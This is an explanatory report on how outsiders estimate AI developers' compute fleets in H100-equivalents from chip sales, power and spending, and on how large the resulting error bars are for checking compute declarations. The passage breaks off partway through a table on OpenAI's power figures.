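# Error bars in estimates of an AI developer's total compute

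## What is being estimated, and why the size of the error matters

An AI developer's total compute is the computing capacity it can use to do research, train models and run them for users. This capacity comes from AI chips, specialized processors that data centers hold by the hundred thousand. Developers rarely publish an exact count, so outsiders estimate it from public information about how many chips the manufacturers sold, how much electricity the developer's data centers can take, and how much money the developer spent. Converting any of these figures into a number of chips takes several assumptions, and each assumption adds an error.

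A rough estimate of a developer's compute is often enough. An estimate that is off by 30% would still correctly show whether OpenAI had more compute than SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it) at the end of 2025. Rough estimates are much less useful for checking a promise. Suppose a developer promises to build only certain kinds of AI and declares what its chips are doing to support that promise. An outsider estimates how many chips the developer has and subtracts the number it declared. The remainder is either error in the estimate or chips doing undeclared work, and the subtraction alone can't show which.

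A tool-only commitment makes this pressing. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human defines "Tool AI" as AI that people control and use, rather than a rival or a replacement, and argues that nobody should yet build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A developer that secretly trained such a system would breach the commitment even if it never released it, because the commitment covers what the developer builds.

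Exactly where the line runs is still open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for narrow agents, such as a system that can only drive a car. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators measure agency and set a ceiling on it. A count of chips can show how much capacity a developer has for undeclared work, which is presumably why *Keep The Future Human* also asks for standardized tracking of computing power. But the same hardware can train a tool or an agent, so the count can't show which side of either line a model falls on.

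*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) takes two terms from arms control. Completeness means inspectors have accounted for every chip that could train a model. Correctness means the chips they know about do what the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes undeclared work in known data centers whose use nobody has fully accounted for from undeclared work in hidden data centers.

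An outside estimate of total compute helps check whether a developer has declared all its chips. If the estimate is 1.7 million chips and the developer declared 1.5 million, the difference of 200,000 needs explaining. An estimate that is too high can suggest undeclared chips that don't exist. Even if the two numbers agree, the developer may still have undeclared chips, because the estimate could be too low. And even an accurate estimate can't show whether a developer that declared every chip is lying about what 40,000 of them are doing, which requires inspecting the work itself.

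### The unit

Developers use chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts instead convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short number format. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes the most detailed estimates, divides another chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's to convert it to H100e. By that rule, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100e and one Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66.

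Eight bits is a reasonable choice because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models, and the major labs also use them for training. The choice usually doesn't change the ratios between chips either, because halving the length of the format tends to double peak speed on any chip.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Computing work, as distinct from speed, is measured in FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. An H100 running at its full rated speed would do about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day.

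No chip sustains its rated speed in practice, because that figure assumes the arithmetic units never have to wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the organization's hardware research, lists a new index from November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips when comparing hardware for inference (running a finished model). Jason Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. So the average H100e could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work at the end of the year as at the start. Training puts different demands on a chip, so the same correction may not apply there, but the result is a good reason not to treat H100e as a measure of useful output.

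### Owned, available and used

People use the word "compute" for at least four quantities: chips owned, chips available, chip-hours and operations performed. Nobody can check a declaration of one against an estimate of another.

Defensible answers to "how much compute does Google have?" can differ by a factor of about three, depending on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025. Only about 3.4 million were running, because new chips spend weeks or months in transit, in storage or being installed. Of those 3.4 million, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had perhaps 1.6 million. The rest served cloud customers, advertising systems and Google's other products.

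OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 280,000 H100e, but a count by owner still puts those chips under SpaceX. The relevant number for checking a declaration is the developer's fleet, meaning all the AI chips it can use on a given date, whether it owns them, rents them or gets them from a parent company.

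It isn't always clear which chips belong in a developer's fleet. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and Epoch AI leaves these out of OpenAI's total, though they might add up to roughly 25%. It includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. Neither choice is wrong, but if a developer's declaration and an analyst's estimate use different definitions, the totals will differ even without a measurement error or a secret project.

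A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so a year's chip-hours are the average fleet over the year multiplied by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Using the year-end fleet instead gives a large overestimate when the fleet is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over 2025, which makes just under 8 billion chip-hours, whereas the year-end fleet would give 15 billion.

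To go further and estimate the operations performed, an analyst multiplies chip-hours by rated speed, occupancy (the share of time the chips have a job) and model FLOP utilization (the share of rated speed the job achieves). Epoch AI does not attempt this. Its estimates of compute "used" by each developer measure compute available for use, so a rented chip that sits idle counts in full.

### Three routes to the fleet

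The first route starts from chips sold:

*Fleet = chips owned × share in operation × developer's share*

Epoch AI's central values for Google DeepMind are 4.98 million H100 equivalents, 0.69 and 0.46, which multiply to 1.58 million H100 equivalents. This method suits labs inside large companies that buy their own hardware, so it also works for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The second starts from electricity:

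*Fleet = IT power ÷ IT power per H100e*

IT power is the peak power draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI makes small adjustments to reach 1.95 gigawatts, from which it estimates 1.74 million H100e, or about 1,120 watts per H100e.

The third starts from money:

*Fleet = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)*

Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2024 are that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud compute and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour. At those rates, Anthropic could rent about 209,000 H100e around the clock.

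An analyst's choice of method depends mostly on what has leaked or what a company has chosen to disclose. OpenAI is the only big lab that has published its power capacity year by year. Anthropic's power figure for 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, its chief competitor, wrote for investors. SpaceXAI has stated how many chips most of its main data centers hold, so analysts can use a more direct method.

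The public record is too incomplete for the more obvious method, which is to find every data center and add up their compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of known clusters and estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Commercial research firms such as SemiAnalysis have more information, which they sell. Epoch AI's estimates rely heavily on the part of such research that becomes public, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership.

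### How analysts state the error

All three formulas multiply and divide, so this report expresses errors as factors. If the true price per chip-hour is 1.3 times what the analyst assumed, the true fleet is 1.3 times smaller than the estimate, whatever the fleet's size. An error of "1.4 times either way" on an estimate of 1 million H100e means a range from about 714,000 (1 million divided by 1.4) to 1.4 million. Plus-or-minus amounts work tolerably for small errors but fail for large ones. An error of 2.5 times either way gives a range of 400,000 to 2.5 million, while "plus or minus 150%" would allow for a negative number of chips.

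The range is usually a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimate. The estimator thinks the true value is 90% likely to lie inside it. Even if the intervals are well calibrated, an analyst who estimates five fleets a year should expect a true value to fall outside about once every two years.

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models to get the interval. The analyst first gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, for instance, the price per H100e-hour is 90% likely to lie between about $1.50 and $2.50, with values near $1.95 the most likely. The computer then draws a random value for each input and applies the formula. One draw might pair spending of $4.0 billion a year with a price of $1.70, which gives 269,000 H100e. The next might pair $3.0 billion with $2.30, which gives 149,000. After many draws, the analyst sorts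 the results and finds the median, which serves as the central estimate, and the two percentiles that bound the interval. In this case the median is 209,000 and the interval is 145,000 to 298,000, a factor of about 1.4 either side of the median.

The large number of draws can make the result look more scientific than it is. The draws correctly show what the input ranges imply, but they add no evidence about the inputs, and some of the ranges are a researcher's judgment. Epoch AI acknowledges "some guesswork involved" and describes its range for Google DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024, 25% to 75%, as "a fairly unprincipled guess". An interval built on such an input is an honest statement of what one informed group believes, but a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a measurement with a known failure rate.

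Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt which has more compute, as Epoch AI points out. This can happen when the same error shifts both estimates in the same direction. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than analysts think, the estimates for all its customers are too low.

Epoch AI published estimates for all five of the largest US developers on September 9, 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table shows the estimates for the end of 2025, and its last two columns are calculated from the intervals.

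| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Median ÷ low end | High end ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

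The SpaceXAI row follows the Epoch AI methodology page. The launch announcement listed 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The intervals are widest for the two labs inside larger companies, where the analyst has to guess how the parent divides its chips.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A factor of 1.4 therefore covers far more chips now than it did a year ago. The interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was already more than 900,000 H100e wide, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would occupy about 32,500 H100e.

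## Counting the chips

An estimate based on chip sales starts with the revenue that chipmakers report every quarter. An analyst divides this revenue by the price per chip to get the number of chips sold, then works out how many of those chips the developer can use. The error is modest for the revenue but large for the developer's chip count.

### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue from them in more useful detail than its rivals do. Its "compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment, was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, 95–99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

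Nvidia doesn't consistently report how much revenue comes from each type of chip, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from the company's comments on its earnings. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and "nearly 70%" of data center compute revenue in the next quarter. The mix affects the compute estimate because the chips differ in price and computing power. In 2025 a Blackwell chip cost perhaps 45% more than an H100 but counted as about 2.5 H100e. The H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls on China, cost less than half as much as an H100.

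Nvidia publishes no price list for most of these chips. Epoch AI takes its price ranges from press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. The last column of the table is calculated from these ranges.

| Chip | Price per chip | Error either way |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.22 times |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1.14 times |
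| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1.13 times |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.17 times |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.22 times |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | 1.13 times |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 | 1.14 times |

If all $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in that first big quarter came from B200s, Nvidia sold 333,000 of them at $33,000 each or 262,000 at $42,000.

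It's harder to decide what the price should include. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Dividing revenue from those servers by the price of a bare chip would therefore overcount the chips by about 38%. The error in the total is smaller because other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers. One estimate from 2023 put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by widening its price ranges. It calls its B200 range "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of $35,000–40,000.

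### Checking the model against Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Huang was counting dies, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, 7.5% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too low.

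The two estimates add up to within about 2% of the disclosed 7 million chips because their errors partly cancel. The error in total computing power is larger, since each Blackwell provides more than each of the other chips. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below Nvidia's 11.6 million.

The Hopper match is weak evidence that dividing revenue by price works, because Epoch AI adjusted its prices partly to get that match. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million chips, a million more than Huang's count. Epoch AI took his count into account when it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025. Its *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that made their code use higher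 prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had been. Using Nvidia's disclosure this way is sensible, since ignoring it would make the estimate worse.

Blackwell is a fairer test because Epoch AI did not close that gap. Rounding can't explain it, since 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. Moving enough of it to Blackwell to bring the Hopper count down to 4 million would add roughly 210,000 Blackwells, a little under half of the shortfall. The rest could come from price estimates that are too high, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell models than Epoch AI assumed. Allowing for an error of 15–20% in counts of Nvidia's recent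 chips seems fair.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers, so the chips have no market price. Through 2025, Google bought its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and arranges their manufacture. Google doesn't disclose how many it bought.

Epoch AI therefore estimates both the spending and the price. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors brought in roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably paid about 90% of the $13 billion, which comes to some $12 billion. For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of each TPU's parts and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

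*Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make. Google pays $10,000 for it if Broadcom's margin is 50%, and about $14,300 if the margin is 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000. Other published estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The product mix matters even more than the margin. Google's $12 billion would buy 1 million TPUv7s or 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e, and outsiders have little evidence about the actual mix. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. When Epoch revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36% because the new mix had more of the powerful chips.

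Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 missed by more. The researchers thought about 1 million of the chips were running at two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, they had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips the two campuses held. In January 2026 they published a total of 2.5 million. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Most of the error seems to have come from the guessed share. The version of the calculation that Epoch AI now publishes for comparison gives 1.9 million, which implies that the two campuses held 54% of all Trainium2 chips, while Amazon's figure implies 74%.

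Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived. Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity and the date of the statement could add an error of about 10%.

Google's chips have become harder to count since then, because Broadcom has more customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. A mistake in dividing Broadcom's revenue among its customers can now credit one AI developer with another's chips. Shipments are also large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

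Across all chipmakers, most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. The estimates leave out several smaller chip families, such as Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia, which Epoch AI thinks add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. They also include chips that owners have retired, though sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

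### Tracing chips to their owners

Nvidia rarely says who bought what, and many of its direct customers are server manufacturers that resell the chips. It does say how much of its data center revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud and data center businesses: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, they accounted for slightly over half of that revenue.

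Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides that half among the five, starting from analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI then checks these shares against what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. Meta's share, for instance, could have stayed at 11% in 2025 only if chips had become a smaller part of its spending, which seems unlikely during a rush to build AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13%.

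Big buyers get discounts, so their share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips. Suppose hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price and hyperscalers pay 90%, so they get 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as their spending would buy at the average price. With a 5% discount the factor is about 1.03. This correction is small and much better understood than the analysts' estimates of revenue share.

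Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. The paper uses the word "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents (H100e), so that is almost certainly the unit. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to "Other".

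The "Other" category is nearly twice the size of OpenAI's fleet. It includes Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e, along with national AI projects and dozens of neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even when analysts know who owns a chip, they know little about who uses it, since any developer can rent from a neocloud.

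The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, discloses enough for a much tighter estimate. It reported 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and has published its power capacity for every quarter since. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. That interval, 3% either way, is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's own cross-check, which uses the ratio of chips to power from a data center in Texas, gives 734,000, below the bottom of the interval.

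Ownership estimates can also contain bookkeeping mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership records an April 15, 2026 correction to data that had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The model had in effect counted those chips twice, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. The published intervals didn't account for this error, because a Monte Carlo model varies its inputs but repeats any mistake in its formulas on every draw. The correction brought the ownership total back into line with the separate sales total. The mistake probably made little difference to estimates for the five big developers, since the extra chips were all in "Other", but it could have misled anyone looking for unexplained chips.

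### Smuggled chips

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China without a license, but smugglers have supplied many of them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is more than a factor of 2 in either direction.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much compute was smuggled into China. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. The researchers reduce this figure to allow for false allegations and for shipments that never reached China, then divide by the share of smuggling that is detected. They think this share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is 530,000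 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, with an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. This gives 700,000 chips (230,000 to 2.3 million). The combined estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the first.

The two results are close enough to be mildly reassuring. Other published estimates add less support than they seem to. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. But Zakaria and Epoch AI, in its model of the Chinese market, both built on Grunewald and Fist's estimate, so a mistake in it could affect all three.

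One alleged case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports say that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has yet proven where the other 50,000 went.

Smuggling hardly affects the estimates for the big US developers. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips reached China through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, and that none came from the sales it credits to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. A developer could also hide chip purchases by using similar intermediaries. An analyst working from sales data would then attribute those chips to another buyer, most likely in the "Other" category.

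### Delivered but not running

Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer may be a server assembler. Epoch AI assumes that the chips then take between 0.5 and 2 quarters to start running in a data center, most likely about one.

When a fleet is growing fast, a three-month delay before new chips start running substantially reduces the share in use. Google owned about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. At a steady rate, that is growth of 38% a quarter, so with a one-quarter delay, 72% of the year-end fleet would be running. The share would be 85% with a delay of half a quarter and 52% with a delay of two quarters. Epoch AI's model gives a median of 69% and an interval of 55% to 88%. If a company's fleet grew by 20% a year, more than 95% of its chips would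 be running after a one-quarter delay.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence on these delays. CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months, then cut it to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, overheating server racks reportedly delayed many of the first big Blackwell installations by months. An average across such different conditions may be a poor guide to a particular company in a given quarter.

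Using a single delay for every chip can also bias the estimate. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year while the rest start running immediately. With Google's numbers, all 1.36 million H100e from 2024 and a third of the 3.62 million added during 2025 would be running by the end of 2025, for a total of 2.57 million. An analyst who applied a one-year delay to every chip would get 1.36 million, about 53% of that total.

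The gap between owned and running chips makes a declaration harder to check. By Epoch AI's central estimates, at the end of 2025 Google owned about 1.5 million H100e that it had not yet switched on. Nobody could tell from sales records whether a particular batch was still in its crates or already being used for something undeclared.

### The lab's share of its parent's chips

The last link is the weakest, because neither Google nor Meta says how much of its compute its AI lab gets.

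For DeepMind, Epoch AI divides Google's running chips into those that serve the cloud business and those that serve everything else:

*DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's share of cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's share of the rest*

Google's chief financial officer said the cloud business took around half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025. It isn't clear whether that means half the power, half the money or half the processing speed. Some of the cloud half counts as DeepMind's, because it runs the lab's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI puts this portion at 35%, with an interval of 20% to 61%. DeepMind's portion of the other half covers research, training and consumer products, and Epoch AI puts it at 57%, with an interval of 40% to 81%. Using the central values, DeepMind's total share is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46% of Google's running fleet,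 with an interval of 32% to 67%.

The evidence behind these percentages is indirect. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini probably had fewer business users than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so serving them should have taken less than 1 million H100e. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, which suggests that DeepMind's research budget was comparable to OpenAI's.

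SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If the cloud business had half, only 10% would have been left for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini combined. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or mean something other than it appears to.

Meta has told outsiders even less. In early 2025 it said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes the recommender systems that select posts and advertisements. The lab could still get most of the AI spending, because the core business may also include things other than AI. Suppose that AI of all kinds took 70% of capital spending and the core business took 51%, including 30 percentage points for things other than AI. Recommenders would then take 21 of the 70 points,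 or 30% of the AI spending, leaving up to 70% for the lab. If the core business took much more than 51%, the lab's share could be far smaller.

SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to Meta Superintelligence Labs, while some commentators on a podcast thought that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's chips. Based on these estimates, Epoch AI chose a range of roughly 33% to 80%, which it calls "pretty rough".

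The table follows both labs through the chain. The errors are calculated from Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Error either way | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owns (H100e) | 4.98M (4.25M–5.85M) | 1.17 times | 2.31M (1.87M–2.84M) | 1.23 times |
| Share running | 69% (55–88%) | 1.26 times | 74% (62–91%) | 1.21 times |
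| Lab's share | 46% (32–67%) | 1.45 times | 52% (33–81%) | 1.57 times |
| Lab's part of the parent's fleet (H100e) | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 1.59 times | 0.89M (0.53M–1.52M) | 1.69 times |

Meta's lab may also have used some rented chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 25% chance that it used none and adds a median of 91,000 H100e, which brings the lab's total to 996,000.

For both labs, the guess about the lab's share of its parent's chips adds much more error than the chip count does. Knowing exactly how many chips Google owns would reduce the error in the estimate of DeepMind's fleet only from a factor of 1.59 to about 1.55, while knowing DeepMind's share would reduce it to about 1.33. For Meta's lab, the exact chip count would reduce the error from a factor of 1.69 to about 1.63, and the lab's share would reduce it to about 1.33. These figures assume that the errors at each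 step are independent. Better research on Nvidia's prices would therefore barely improve either estimate.

The lab's share can also change without anyone outside the company being able to tell. If Google gave DeepMind another 10% of its running fleet, the lab would gain about 340,000 H100e without anyone buying a chip or building a data center.

A regulator could avoid guessing a developer's share of its parent company's chips by making the parent declare all of them. The estimate of Google's running fleet is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.3 in either direction. But the fleet is so much larger than DeepMind's share that the interval is wider in absolute terms, at 1.9 million H100e compared with 1.5 million for DeepMind alone. Google would also have to account for the chips used for search, advertising and cloud customers, most of which have nothing to do with building frontier AI.

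### SpaceXAI, where the company gives the numbers

For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI can skip most of these steps and add up the chips at each site. Colossus 1, in Memphis, had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2, nearby, had 110,000 Blackwells, or about 278,000 H100e. The total is about 554,000 H100e.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly about dates. A second phase of Colossus 2, also with 110,000 Blackwells, was running by April 2026. Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggests it wasn't running in January, but the researchers allow a one-in-three chance that part of it was already running at the end of December. They add 30,000 to 122,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips, a range they check against the cloud and infrastructure costs in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. The result is a median of 635,000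 H100e and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The interval extends further upward than downward because the second phase could only have added chips.

An error of 1.1 to 1.2 times is excellent for this field, but it depends on trusting the company's statements. SpaceX is now publicly traded, which gives it legal reasons to be accurate, and satellite images offer some check on when its buildings came into use. However, a developer hiding a project would have a strong reason to leave a site out of its statements, and the narrow interval would then cover only the chips it disclosed.

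SpaceX's chips have also become harder to assign since 2025. By mid-2026 its two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that this left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, possibly fewer because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, starting in October 2026. An analyst estimating SpaceXAI's fleet now has to work out how SpaceX divides its chips, just as an analyst must do for Google and Meta.

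## Converting electrical power into chips

If a developer discloses how many gigawatts its chips can draw, an analyst can estimate how many chips it has without most of the guesswork about who bought which ones. The analyst only needs to know how much power each chip requires, which depends on the chip model and on how much of the electricity goes to cooling, network switches and the rest of the server.

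### From facility power to chips

Facility power is all the power a data center draws. Dividing it by power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, a site needs 140 MW to supply 100 MW of computing equipment. The other 40 MW goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Most published PUEs are annual averages, calculated by dividing the energy a facility used over a year by the energy its computing equipment used. Converting a site's power capacity into a number of chips requires the peak PUE, which is the most power the facility can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. The peak is usually a little higher than the average because cooling needs more power on hot days. In its documentation for a database of AI data centers, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a particular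 site.

Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4 is the average of 1.44, which the Uptime Institute reports for data centers above 30 MW, and 1.35, which SemiAnalysis uses for sites with Nvidia's AI chips. The Uptime figure is a yearly average for data centers in general, so it is only a proxy for the peak PUE of a new AI site. PUE also depends heavily on the operator, and Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) describes a campus planned for Anthropic in Louisiana that would draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, a ratio of 1.35, which is close to the default.

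Some IT power runs the switches that connect servers and the machines that manage them, rather than the servers that hold the AI chips. Epoch AI divides IT power by 1.14 to allow for this, a figure it took from Nvidia's reference design for a large cluster and from conversations with experts. It uses the same figure for every type of chip, with a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35 in its model of OpenAI. A value of 1.00 would mean there was no equipment outside the servers, which is impossible in a real cluster, so the low end makes sense mainly as an allowance for servers that need less than their rated power.

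The last divisor is the server power per chip. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips and has a rated maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The chip itself accounts for 700 W of that, and the processors, memory, fans and networking inside the server account for the rest. For the GB200, a Blackwell system with 72 chips in one rack, the figure is 1,833 W per chip.

| Power per chip | H100 | GB200 |
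|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With non-server equipment (× 1.14), which gives IT power | 1,454 W | 2,090 W |
| With cooling and losses (× 1.4), which gives facility power | 2,035 W | 2,925 W |
| Computing power | 1 H100e | 2.53 H100e |
| Facility power per H100e | 2,035 W | 1,156 W |

A site with 1 GW of facility power could therefore run about 491,000 H100e if it held only H100s, or 865,000 if it held only GB200s. The chip type changes the estimate by a factor of 1.76, more than any plausible error in the PUE. The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a unit that contains two Blackwell chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single chips, so an analyst who takes the name literally would count twice as many.

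### OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the company's compute as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, 2026). Friar didn't specify in the post whether these figures are IT power or facility power, or which date in each year they describe.

Epoch AI treats them as year-end figures and converts the last one in these steps:

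| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
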